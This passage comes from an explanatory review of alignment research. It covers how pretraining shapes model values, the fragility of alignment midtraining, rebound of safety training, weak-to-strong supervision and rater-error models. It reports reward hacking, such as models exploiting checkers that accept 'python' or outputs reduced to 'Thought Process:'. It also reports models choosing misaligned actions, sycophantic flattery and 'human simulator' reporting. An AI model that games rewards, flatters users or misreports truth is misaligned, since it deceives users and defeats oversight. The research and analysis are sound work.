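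Two public models also did well on the same test without the added documents about well-behaved AI. With the same system prompt, OLMo-2 7B chose the misaligned action on 8 per cent of the article questions and OLMo-3 7B on 13 per cent. Their pretraining and fine-tuning both differed from those in the experiment, so we can't say which was responsible for the low rates.

### Values added from the first token

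Minder and colleagues tested the effect of timing more directly. They inserted a comment into about a tenth of the documents in a 500-billion-token pretraining set. A model wrote these comments in the first person, judging the preceding text by the principles of a written constitution. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about half a per cent of the training data.

Two 3-billion-parameter models were trained on the same comments, one throughout pretraining and the other only in midtraining, and then went through identical SFT. On moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the first model chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often than the second. The first model ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, while the second ranked learning and creativity highest, as did a model trained without the comments. In a smaller experiment, with 1.7-billion-parameter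 models trained on 100 billion tokens, the difference on the dilemmas was only about 4 points.

This seems to contradict Tice and colleagues, who found that documents introduced late in training worked well. Their documents described AI systems in situations much like those in the test, whereas the comments responded to ordinary web text. Late training may be enough to teach a model what an AI does in a familiar kind of dilemma, but changing its general priorities may take longer.

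Timing may not be the only reason for the midtraining model's weaker result. In midtraining, Minder and colleagues trained the model to predict the comments but not the documents around them. In the smaller experiment, they kept the comments throughout pretraining but stopped training the model to predict the harmful documents, and most of the improvement in following the constitution disappeared. The two cases aren't the same, because the midtraining model had trained on those documents earlier, but training it to predict only the comments could still explain some of its weaker result.

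The early values also depended on fine-tuning to bring them out. The usual SFT answers came from an AI model writing in the voice of the inserted comments. When the researchers used ordinary answers to the same prompts, the special advantage on the dilemmas largely disappeared. Values from pretraining can therefore be present in a model without determining how the assistant behaves.

Another test removed every SFT example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early comments still cited the missing articles at an average of 21 per cent of its usual rate, while the model without comments never did. The first model had retained something it could only have learned in pretraining, although citing a principle is easier than acting on it.

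Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining", but their experiments don't support a claim that strong. They used only SFT, and varied the share of safety examples without training directly on the dilemmas. When Bhatia and colleagues used DPO on preference pairs that consistently opposed abortion, that stance became the default in a model that had rarely expressed it.

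### When fine-tuning points the other way

Researchers at Anthropic have also found that training on documents can influence what models learn in later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification of how they should behave. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that training Claude on documents about its constitution improved its conduct in unfamiliar tasks, and that the effect could last through reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's shorter account of the work, *Teaching Claude why*, fictional stories about admirable AIs also helped, unlike in the experiments by Tice and colleagues.

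OpenAI had less success when it followed up the work on self-fulfilling misalignment in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). The effects of midtraining tended to disappear during training for reasoning, and midtraining did not clearly improve results on more realistic tests of chat and agentic behaviour.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for conditions under which such effects break down. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. The AI can either follow a charter, which gives work to the qualified crews with the fewest runs that year, or choose the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They trained a second version on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.

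They then fine-tuned both versions on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the charter version followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the profit version chose profit 92 per cent of the time. The examples fitted both motives equally well, so the difference came from the earlier documents.

Next, the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones where the dispatcher acted on the opposite motive. The charter version now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the profit version chose profit 46 per cent of the time. The profit motive may have survived better because ordinary pretraining text contains many people who seek profit, whereas the charter existed only in the researchers' documents.

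This fragility fits the view that fine-tuning selects among motives the model already has. Suppose the documents make the charter nine times as likely as profit to be the dispatcher's motive, and a profit-seeker is only twice as likely as a charter-follower to make each choice where the two motives conflict. Four such choices turn odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the charter into odds of 16 to 9 against it. The other 98 per cent of the examples don't change the odds, because both kinds of dispatcher would act the same way in them.

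Reinforcement learning made the model follow the charter less, even though the charter and the lowest price led to the same answer in every training example. In a test with Gemma-4-26B-A4B, after SFT on these ambiguous examples, the charter version followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control model. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of task, without written reasoning, the difference was 8 points. Finding the cheapest crew takes a single comparison, while following the charter means applying several rules in order. A model that sometimes misapplies the rules would therefore earn more reward by comparing prices. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some rules or was ignoring them. When it did write out its reasoning, it often considered the charter's rules, and sometimes quoted them, before choosing the cheapest crew anyway.

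These results come mainly from one invented setting, usually with one training run per condition. A motive learned from 190 million tokens of synthetic text may also be easier to remove than one learned from trillions of tokens of human writing.

### Why a model might spring back

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the influence of pretraining is hard to remove because of the quantity of data involved. The paper calls this elasticity and divides it into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour during fine-tuning, and rebound is an aligned model's tendency to return to that behaviour after a little further training.

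They treat a language model as a compressor, because a model that predicts a dataset well can store it in few bits. But a model of limited size can't compress every dataset perfectly, and when it trains on several at once, the largest dataset has the most influence.

A simplified version shows why size matters. Let N₁ and N₂ be the sizes of the pretraining and alignment datasets, and L₁ and L₂ the model's average loss on each. The best model for the combined data minimises N₁L₁ + N₂L₂. At that minimum, the slopes of the two losses, L₁′ and L₂′, balance:

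N₁ L₁′ + N₂ L₂′ = 0

If the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times larger than the alignment dataset, a small change to the model affects the loss on the alignment data 1,000 times as much as the loss on the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues derive a similar ratio under more detailed assumptions about the data. They compare the effect to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

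The argument describes a model trained on all the data together, whereas developers pretrain first and fine-tune afterwards. Suppose the speaker complies with harmful requests 90 per cent of the time in the pretraining data and 10 per cent in the alignment data. With 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the model that best fits the combined data complies 89.9 per cent of the time. An assistant that reliably refuses is far from that rate, so we can't use the calculation to predict how quickly it would lose its refusals. Ji and colleagues say the main limit of their theory is a different assumption, about how probability is spread over the responses in each dataset.

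### Testing resistance and rebound

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues divided an SFT dataset into three equal parts and saved the model after training on each. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones (forward alignment) and later versions on answers from earlier ones (inverse alignment). Training loss was lower for inverse alignment in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. The difference was sometimes clear (0.167 vs. 0.235) and sometimes tiny (0.1719 vs. 0.1721).

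They take this as evidence that models move back towards their pretrained state more readily than away from it. But none of the comparisons returned a model to that state, since even the earliest version had been trained on a third of the SFT data. Later versions had also passed through the earlier states, so they may have been relearning earlier behaviour. And the two directions used different answers as training data. If the later models wrote less predictable answers, the loss on those answers would be higher whatever the model's history.

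"Language Models Resist Alignment" tests for rebound by training Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. It repeats the test with positive and then negative film reviews. The more safe or positive examples a model had seen, the faster its score fell when training switched to unsafe or negative ones, and the score often ended up lower. The fall then slowed, which the paper attributes to the model nearing its pretrained behaviour. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

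However, a model that trains on unsafe answers should become less safe even if it has no tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour. A model that strongly prefers safe answers gives unsafe ones a very low probability, so each unsafe example produces a large loss and usually a large update. The updates then shrink as the model learns to predict such examples. This would produce the same fast fall in safety and later slowdown. Larger models often learn faster from any data, which could explain the effect of size.

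Training on harmless data separates the two explanations better, because none of the examples calls for unsafe behaviour. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on 3,000 examples from a harmless dataset, choosing either those that would produce the largest updates to the model or those that would produce medium-sized ones. Attempts to obtain harmful answers from Qwen-2.5-7B succeeded 2.1 per cent of the time before this fine-tuning, 18.4 per cent after training on the large-update examples, and 5.8 per cent after training on the medium-update ones.

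The large-update examples also left the models closer to their pretrained versions, as elasticity predicts. But the examples mostly called for short answers, whereas the models tended to write at length. Training the models out of this assistant style may also have removed some of their refusals. Bach and colleagues checked whether the individual updates pointed back towards the pretrained weights and found only a modest relationship, confined to the final layer.

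Ordinary forgetting is another possible explanation. Networks often lose an earlier skill when they train on something else, because nothing in the new data reinforces it. Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent. When they added 3,000 of the original safety examples, it stayed at about 2 per cent. If the size of the pretraining set pulled models strongly back towards their earlier behaviour, it is a little surprising that so few examples could prevent it.

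Forgetting and elasticity both predict that a model will lose its safety training, but elasticity also predicts that it will return to its pretrained behaviour. The evidence for a full return is weak. For example, Zhang and colleagues' misaligned models only loosely resembled their own base models. But pretraining still has some influence after further training. In the chemistry experiment, the models with comments throughout pretraining lost some of their alignment but still scored higher than the others on constitution-following and the moral dilemmas.

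### What persistence proves

A value may survive fine-tuning because nothing in the training distinguished it from its alternatives, so its survival doesn't show that fine-tuning was unable to change it. The charter survived Baines and colleagues' ambiguous examples, but a few unambiguous ones removed it. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, most of the safety examples were about misuse, so the training similarly contained little that bore on tendencies such as power-seeking.

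Bad values learned in pretraining, like good ones, survive in situations that fine-tuning doesn't cover. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI just before fine-tuning still chose the misaligned action 43 per cent of the time afterwards, despite an instruction to be harmless. A developer who tested it only on the kinds of request its safety training covered might not notice the problem.

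Asking the model about its values might not help either, because its stated values can persist after its behaviour changes. The charter model that had switched to profit after 164 examples retained its knowledge of the charter's rules, and it stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as the model that followed the rules.

Persistence is also weaker evidence for the selection view than it seems. That view predicts that changing the pretraining data will change the finished model's values even when the fine-tuning stays the same. But the same would happen if fine-tuning instilled only the values it demonstrates, because pretraining would still determine the rest. The two views differ most clearly on the values that fine-tuning demonstrates.

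Baines and colleagues tested both cases. The charter had seven clauses, and in one experiment the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of them. On those five, models performed equally well whether or not they had earlier been trained on the charter documents. On the other two, training on the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of following the charter from 19 to 53 per cent, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's rate from 26 to 37 per cent. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' examples of those two clauses with general descriptions.

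## If the starting point is good, how much does rater quality matter?

If fine-tuning can override earlier training on the values it covers, feedback from poor raters could damage those values. Even so, some researchers expect fairly poor raters to be good enough, because a pretrained model already knows so much about what people want.

### The case for tolerating poor raters

The argument has four steps:

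1. Human writing is full of praise, blame and advice, so a model that predicts it well must represent what people want.
2. Such a model can also act on what people want, and does so with appreciable probability when a prompt casts it as an assistant.
3. Feedback therefore doesn't have to define good behaviour. It only has to favour good behaviour over the alternatives.
4. Labels that are right more often than wrong will do that, so raters can make many mistakes.

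Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) state the third step in OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*: "we simply need the weak supervisor to elicit what the strong model already knows". Their example is a model that can write complicated code, which should also know whether the code does what the user asked. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* applies the same idea to ethics. It obtained moral judgements from base models without human labels, and argues that if models already represent human concepts well, "we should not need to 'teach' LMs much about these concepts in post-training".

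The second step is less certain than the first, because a model can represent a value without acting on it by default. The fourth step depends on what kind of mistakes the raters make.

### What wrong labels do to the result

Suppose careful raters prefer a good response to a bad one 80 per cent of the time. A reward model fitted to their labels scores the good response higher by the log-odds, ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. With β at 0.5, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of good behaviour by 4 squared, or 16. A model that starts out behaving well 60 per cent of the time ends at 96 per cent, and one that starts at 10 per cent ends at 64 per cent.

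Now flip 30 per cent of the labels at random. The share that favours the good response becomes

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

The odds in the labels fall to 1.63, and training multiplies the odds of good behaviour by only 2.66. The model that started at 60 per cent ends near 80 per cent, and the one that started at 10 per cent ends near 23 per cent. If every label is reversed, the model that started at 60 per cent falls to about 9 per cent, and the one that started at 10 per cent falls below 1 per cent.

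Random label flips shrink the reward gap without changing its direction, so stronger optimisation can make up for them. Lowering β to 0.18 gives the noisy labels nearly the same effect as clean ones at 0.5. But β divides every reward, including rewards for traits nobody meant to encourage. If the raters also favour flattering answers by a reward gap of 0.5, training multiplies the odds of flattery by 2.7 when β is 0.5 and by 16 when β is 0.18.

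Where the errors fall also matters. Suppose raters judge well on 70 per cent of prompts but their labels are reversed on the rest, perhaps those where the user holds a mistaken belief and wants to hear it confirmed. Overall, 62 per cent of labels still favour the good response, as with random flips. But a reward model that can tell the two kinds of prompt apart learns to favour the good response on most prompts and the bad one when the user is mistaken. The model that started at 60 per cent then behaves well 96 per cent of the time on most prompts, but only 9 per cent of the time with mistaken users.

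### Strong students with weak supervisors

Burns and colleagues tested whether a model can outperform the supervisor that labels its training data. A small model stood in for human raters, and a large one stood in for a future system whose work people can't judge. The researchers first fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, then used its predictions to label new examples. They fine-tuned one copy of the large base model on those labels and another on correct labels, which gave the ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

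PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 70 and the ceiling 80, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that only copied its supervisor would also score 60 and recover none of the gap.

The researchers used base models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language benchmarks, some of them about ethics, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40 per cent from supervisors closer to their own level. When the task was to predict which answers people preferred, using the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10 per cent and almost never more than 20.

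Predicting preferences is the task closest to feedback training, and it supports the optimistic argument least. Burns and colleagues do not settle why. One possible reason is that people's ratings partly reflect a company's instructions and the raters' own tastes, which a base model is less likely to have learned than how to tell whether a film review is positive.

Better methods recovered more. In one method, the researchers rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers even when the labels disagreed. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on the language benchmarks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. The student must therefore already have had most of the relevant knowledge, as claimed in the optimistic argument. On the preference data, students recovered 30 to 40 per cent at best. That required stopping training at the ideal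 moment, which the researchers could find only by checking against correct labels.

The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. With unlimited data, a student trained to match the labels would copy its supervisor perfectly. Adding more feedback from a rater with consistent faults can therefore make the model worse.

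Larger students copied fewer of the mistakes, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human raters. Every language model has had a great deal of practice predicting people, while their students had no particular practice predicting the errors of small models. They call the resulting failure a "human simulator", Christiano and colleagues' term for a model that reports what a person would say instead of what is true.

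A few predictable rater mistakes could outweigh a good starting point. Suppose a base model favours an honest reporter over a human simulator by 1,000 to 1, and a rater makes three predictable mistakes in 60 labels. If the honest reporter gives each mistaken label a probability of 5 per cent and the simulator gives it 99 per cent, the three mistakes shift the odds towards the simulator by a factor of nearly 8,000. Random mistakes would not do this, because the simulator couldn't predict them either.

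Burns and colleagues both support and criticise the optimistic argument, calling their results encouraging but concluding that "naive RLHF will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work". They also measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not use it for reinforcement learning, in which a model can learn to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly.

Later papers, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), kept the same set-up and measure. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found in tests with image models that students recovered less as their distance from the supervisor grew. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error that depend mainly on the weak supervisor and the training objective. It recommends using an accurate, well-calibrated supervisor and not training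 the student too long on the supervisor's labels.

### Learning from two weak answers

Preference training can use poor material in a way that SFT can't. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can improve by learning the difference between two answers, even if it could already write better answers than either. They conclude that "models can learn surprisingly well from paired data that might typically be considered weak".

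The main experiment started from the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Ai2's Tulu 3. It paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one and always labelled the larger model's answer as better. DPO on these pairs raised the average score on eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. DPO on Ai2's own preference data, which used answers from much stronger models and GPT-4o as the judge, raised the average to 63.0.

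Geng and colleagues also tested rater quality by having GPT-4o relabel the same pairs. GPT-4o agreed with the rule "the larger model is right" on 80.5 per cent of them. With GPT-4o's labels, the average score was 62.9, so replacing the crude rule with a capable judge brought no overall gain.

SFT on the preferred answers from weaker models lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. Which answer was labelled as preferred also mattered. Training the model to prefer its own answers over those of a smaller model from the same family raised its average to 64.3, while reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2.

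In a simpler experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it averaged 4.4. But after DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two, it averaged 81.1, making nearly every word a heading. The model had learned that more headings were better, but nothing in the data showed where to stop. The same mechanism that lets a model surpass its examples can also amplify a rater's slight bias to an absurd extreme.

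Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Let α measure how closely a classifier's parameters point in the correct direction, with 1 meaning perfectly. The student has α₀, the better teacher α_c and the worse teacher α_r. Training can improve the student if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × overlap

where the overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's own errors. With teachers at 0.5 and 0.3 and a student at 0.8, the left side is 0.072, so the overlap must be below 0.09. In a classifier with thousands of parameters, unrelated errors hardly overlap at all, and even these poor teachers would help a much better student.

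The condition can fail when teacher and student share the same errors. Human raters and a model trained on human writing may well share errors, for example if both treat a confident tone as a sign of truth. The theorem therefore supports tolerating weak raters mainly when their mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

### Rewards that carry no information

In mathematics, researchers can replace a correct marking program with a useless one and see what the model learns. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, varying only the reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

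| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

At face value, marking at random achieved almost three quarters of the gain from perfect marking. But the result depended on the model. Random and wrong rewards almost never improved Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

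Random rewards can't teach a model to prefer good answers, because on average they score good and bad answers the same. Under the formula, the best model for such a reward is the starting model. Researchers have therefore looked to the optimiser, the test and the model's earlier training to explain the gains seen with random rewards.

Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Before training, about 65 per cent of its answers contained code, and these were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. Training with spurious rewards raised the share with code to over 90 per cent. In a 2026 revision of the paper, they attribute the increase to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability.

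Suppose clipping stops an update from raising a token's probability by more than a fifth. A token at 2 per cent can then rise only to 2.4 per cent. For a token at 90 per cent, the limit would be 108 per cent, which is impossible, so clipping never restricts its rise. Over many random updates, tokens that were already likely can gain probability at the expense of the others. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are, and gives the model no information about which outputs are right.

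More frequent use of code can't explain the whole gain. If neither accuracy with code nor accuracy without it had changed, a model that always used code would have scored 60.9 per cent, a gain of 11.5 points. Training with random rewards raised the score by 21.4 points, so the model's answers must also have improved in some other way.

The scores may have improved because the model had already seen the test. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, report that when given the first 60 per cent of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems word for word, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that spurious rewards push Qwen models from reasoning towards retrieving stored answers. On the AIME 2025 competition, whose questions were written after the models' training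 data ended, correct rewards worked clearly better, and the others changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise several papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, for measuring gains from weak baselines. They write that a trained model "should at least beat the no-cost baseline of few-shot/CoT prompting". That baseline is the untrained model when it is given some examples or asked to reason step by step. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also found that the Qwen base model could probably do better than it did with the prompt format used at the start of training.

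*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the role of earlier training by comparing two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into midtraining. Both trained on the same responses with the same random rewards, yet the outcomes differed, so the cause must have been something in the models themselves.

These results show how much the starting model matters, but they don't show that poor raters are good enough. An optimiser that strengthens whatever the model is already likely to produce will strengthen flattery as well as useful code.

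### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that "the structure of an error matters more than its rate". Most of the studies they cover use automatic checkers, so applying the results to human raters requires some caution. But these checkers let researchers control exactly which mistakes a model trains on.

For random errors, they use a simple measure:

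J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

Flipping 30 per cent of rewards gives a J of 0.4. In theory, a model learns more slowly as J falls towards zero, learns nothing at zero, and learns the wrong thing below it. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40 per cent of questions, and to 75.9 per cent without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent were flipped, which J alone doesn't predict. According to the survey, a KL penalty can also make random errors lower the final score, as in the worked example, so longer training may not close the gap.

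Systematic errors can do far more damage if the model can learn to trigger them. In one controlled experiment on arithmetic, the checker accepted any response containing the word "python". The trained model solved 0.6 per cent of problems, compared with 85.6 per cent under an accurate checker. In another study, an AI judge tended to approve responses that opened as if reasoning would follow. After training, 94 per cent of the model's outputs were just the phrase "Thought Process:".

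A model has to produce the feature that triggers a rater's error before training can reward it. In the arithmetic experiments, the damage depended on how often the original model produced that feature and how much reward it brought. A checker that wrongly accepted answers opening with "Certainly" held accuracy at 64.3 per cent, and the model never exploited an error that occurred only half the time. The pretraining prior therefore helps determine which of a rater's weaknesses are dangerous. A weakness for flattery is easy to find because assistants already flatter users sometimes.

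Label errors that match the model's own mistakes fall between these cases. When researchers replaced correct answers with the model's own wrong ones, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A correction designed for random errors failed here, even when given the true error rate. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so the evidence also comes from a narrow range of models.

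### What people reward in conversation

Human raters can also agree and still reward the wrong thing. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries. Two years earlier, these people had rated chatbot answers for PRISM, the dataset from which Bhatia and colleagues drew their questions. The researchers used the old ratings to train two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one on everyone's preferences together and one that also adapted to each person. Participants then talked to both models, the original Llama, and a Llama model whose prompt described the user, without knowing which was which.

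Preference training succeeded in producing answers that people preferred. Shown one answer from each model, participants chose the personalised model's 31.8 per cent of the time and the pooled model's 28.5 per cent, compared with 22.0 per cent for the original model and 17.7 per cent for the prompted one.

An AI grader then scored the answers from 1 to 10 on several traits, and the researchers estimated how each trait related to people's ratings out of 100, holding length and the other traits constant.

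| Trait | Change with preference training | Rating points per point of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | +0.46 | 4.88 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 |

Sycophancy here means excessive agreement, unwarranted flattery and avoiding disagreement. Relationship-seeking includes claiming shared experiences and acting as a friend instead of a tool. The fine-tuned models' first answers were also 71 characters longer on average, and people favoured longer answers.

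Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of how much each change affected ratings. More specific content would add about 2.2 points, sycophancy 1.1 and relationship-seeking 0.7. The training therefore made the model both more useful and more flattering, and raters rewarded both. Kirk and colleagues warn that traits "people reward in short-term evaluations" may harm users in the long run, though they didn't measure this.

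Half a point on a ten-point scale is a modest change, and the link between traits and ratings is a correlation. But adding more raters wouldn't remove the problem if most people like being agreed with. Bhatia and colleagues found that the paired responses in standard datasets differ little in values, which limits how much raters' mistakes can change a model's opinions. The responses do differ in tone, so those mistakes can still change the model's manner.

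### Which errors a good prior can absorb

On some tasks, raters can't judge the answers at all. Burns and colleagues give the example of judging whether a million lines of complicated code are safe to run. If raters choose at random, the labels contain no reward gap, and under the formula the model stays where it started, however strong the optimisation. If they go by something visible, such as a tidy layout or a confident summary, they introduce a systematic error.

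The table extends the worked example to all these cases. It gives the final share of good behaviour when careful raters would prefer the good response 80 per cent of the time.

| Labels | Start 60%, β = 0.5 | Start 60%, β = 0.1 | Start 10%, β = 0.5 | Start 10%, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As careful raters would give them | 96% | over 99.9% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 30% flipped at random | 80% | 99.5% | 23% | 94% |
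| All reversed on 30% of prompts | 70% | 70% | 45% | 70% |
| No better than chance | 60% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| All reversed | 9% | under 0.001% | 0.7% | under 0.001% |

The optimistic argument holds best when raters' errors are random. Under weak optimisation, a good prior makes up for much of the noise. Strong optimisation makes up for most of the remaining noise, even from a poor starting point. Where raters can't judge, the result depends entirely on the prior, so the argument holds only if the prior is already good enough.

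Systematic rater errors can do harm even when the starting point is good, because strong optimisation removes the protection it gives. An average can hide this harm. When labels are reversed on 30 per cent of prompts and β is 0.1, a model behaves well 70 per cent of the time overall but almost never on the affected prompts. But when the starting point is poor and optimisation is weak, errors concentrated on some prompts do less harm on average than random ones, because they leave a clear signal on the other prompts.

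A developer who doesn't know which kind of error the raters make has to weigh the risk of learning from wrong labels against the risk of gaining too little from correct ones. With β at 2, a model that starts at 60 per cent falls only to 43 per cent if every label is reversed, but rises only to 75 per cent if the raters are right.
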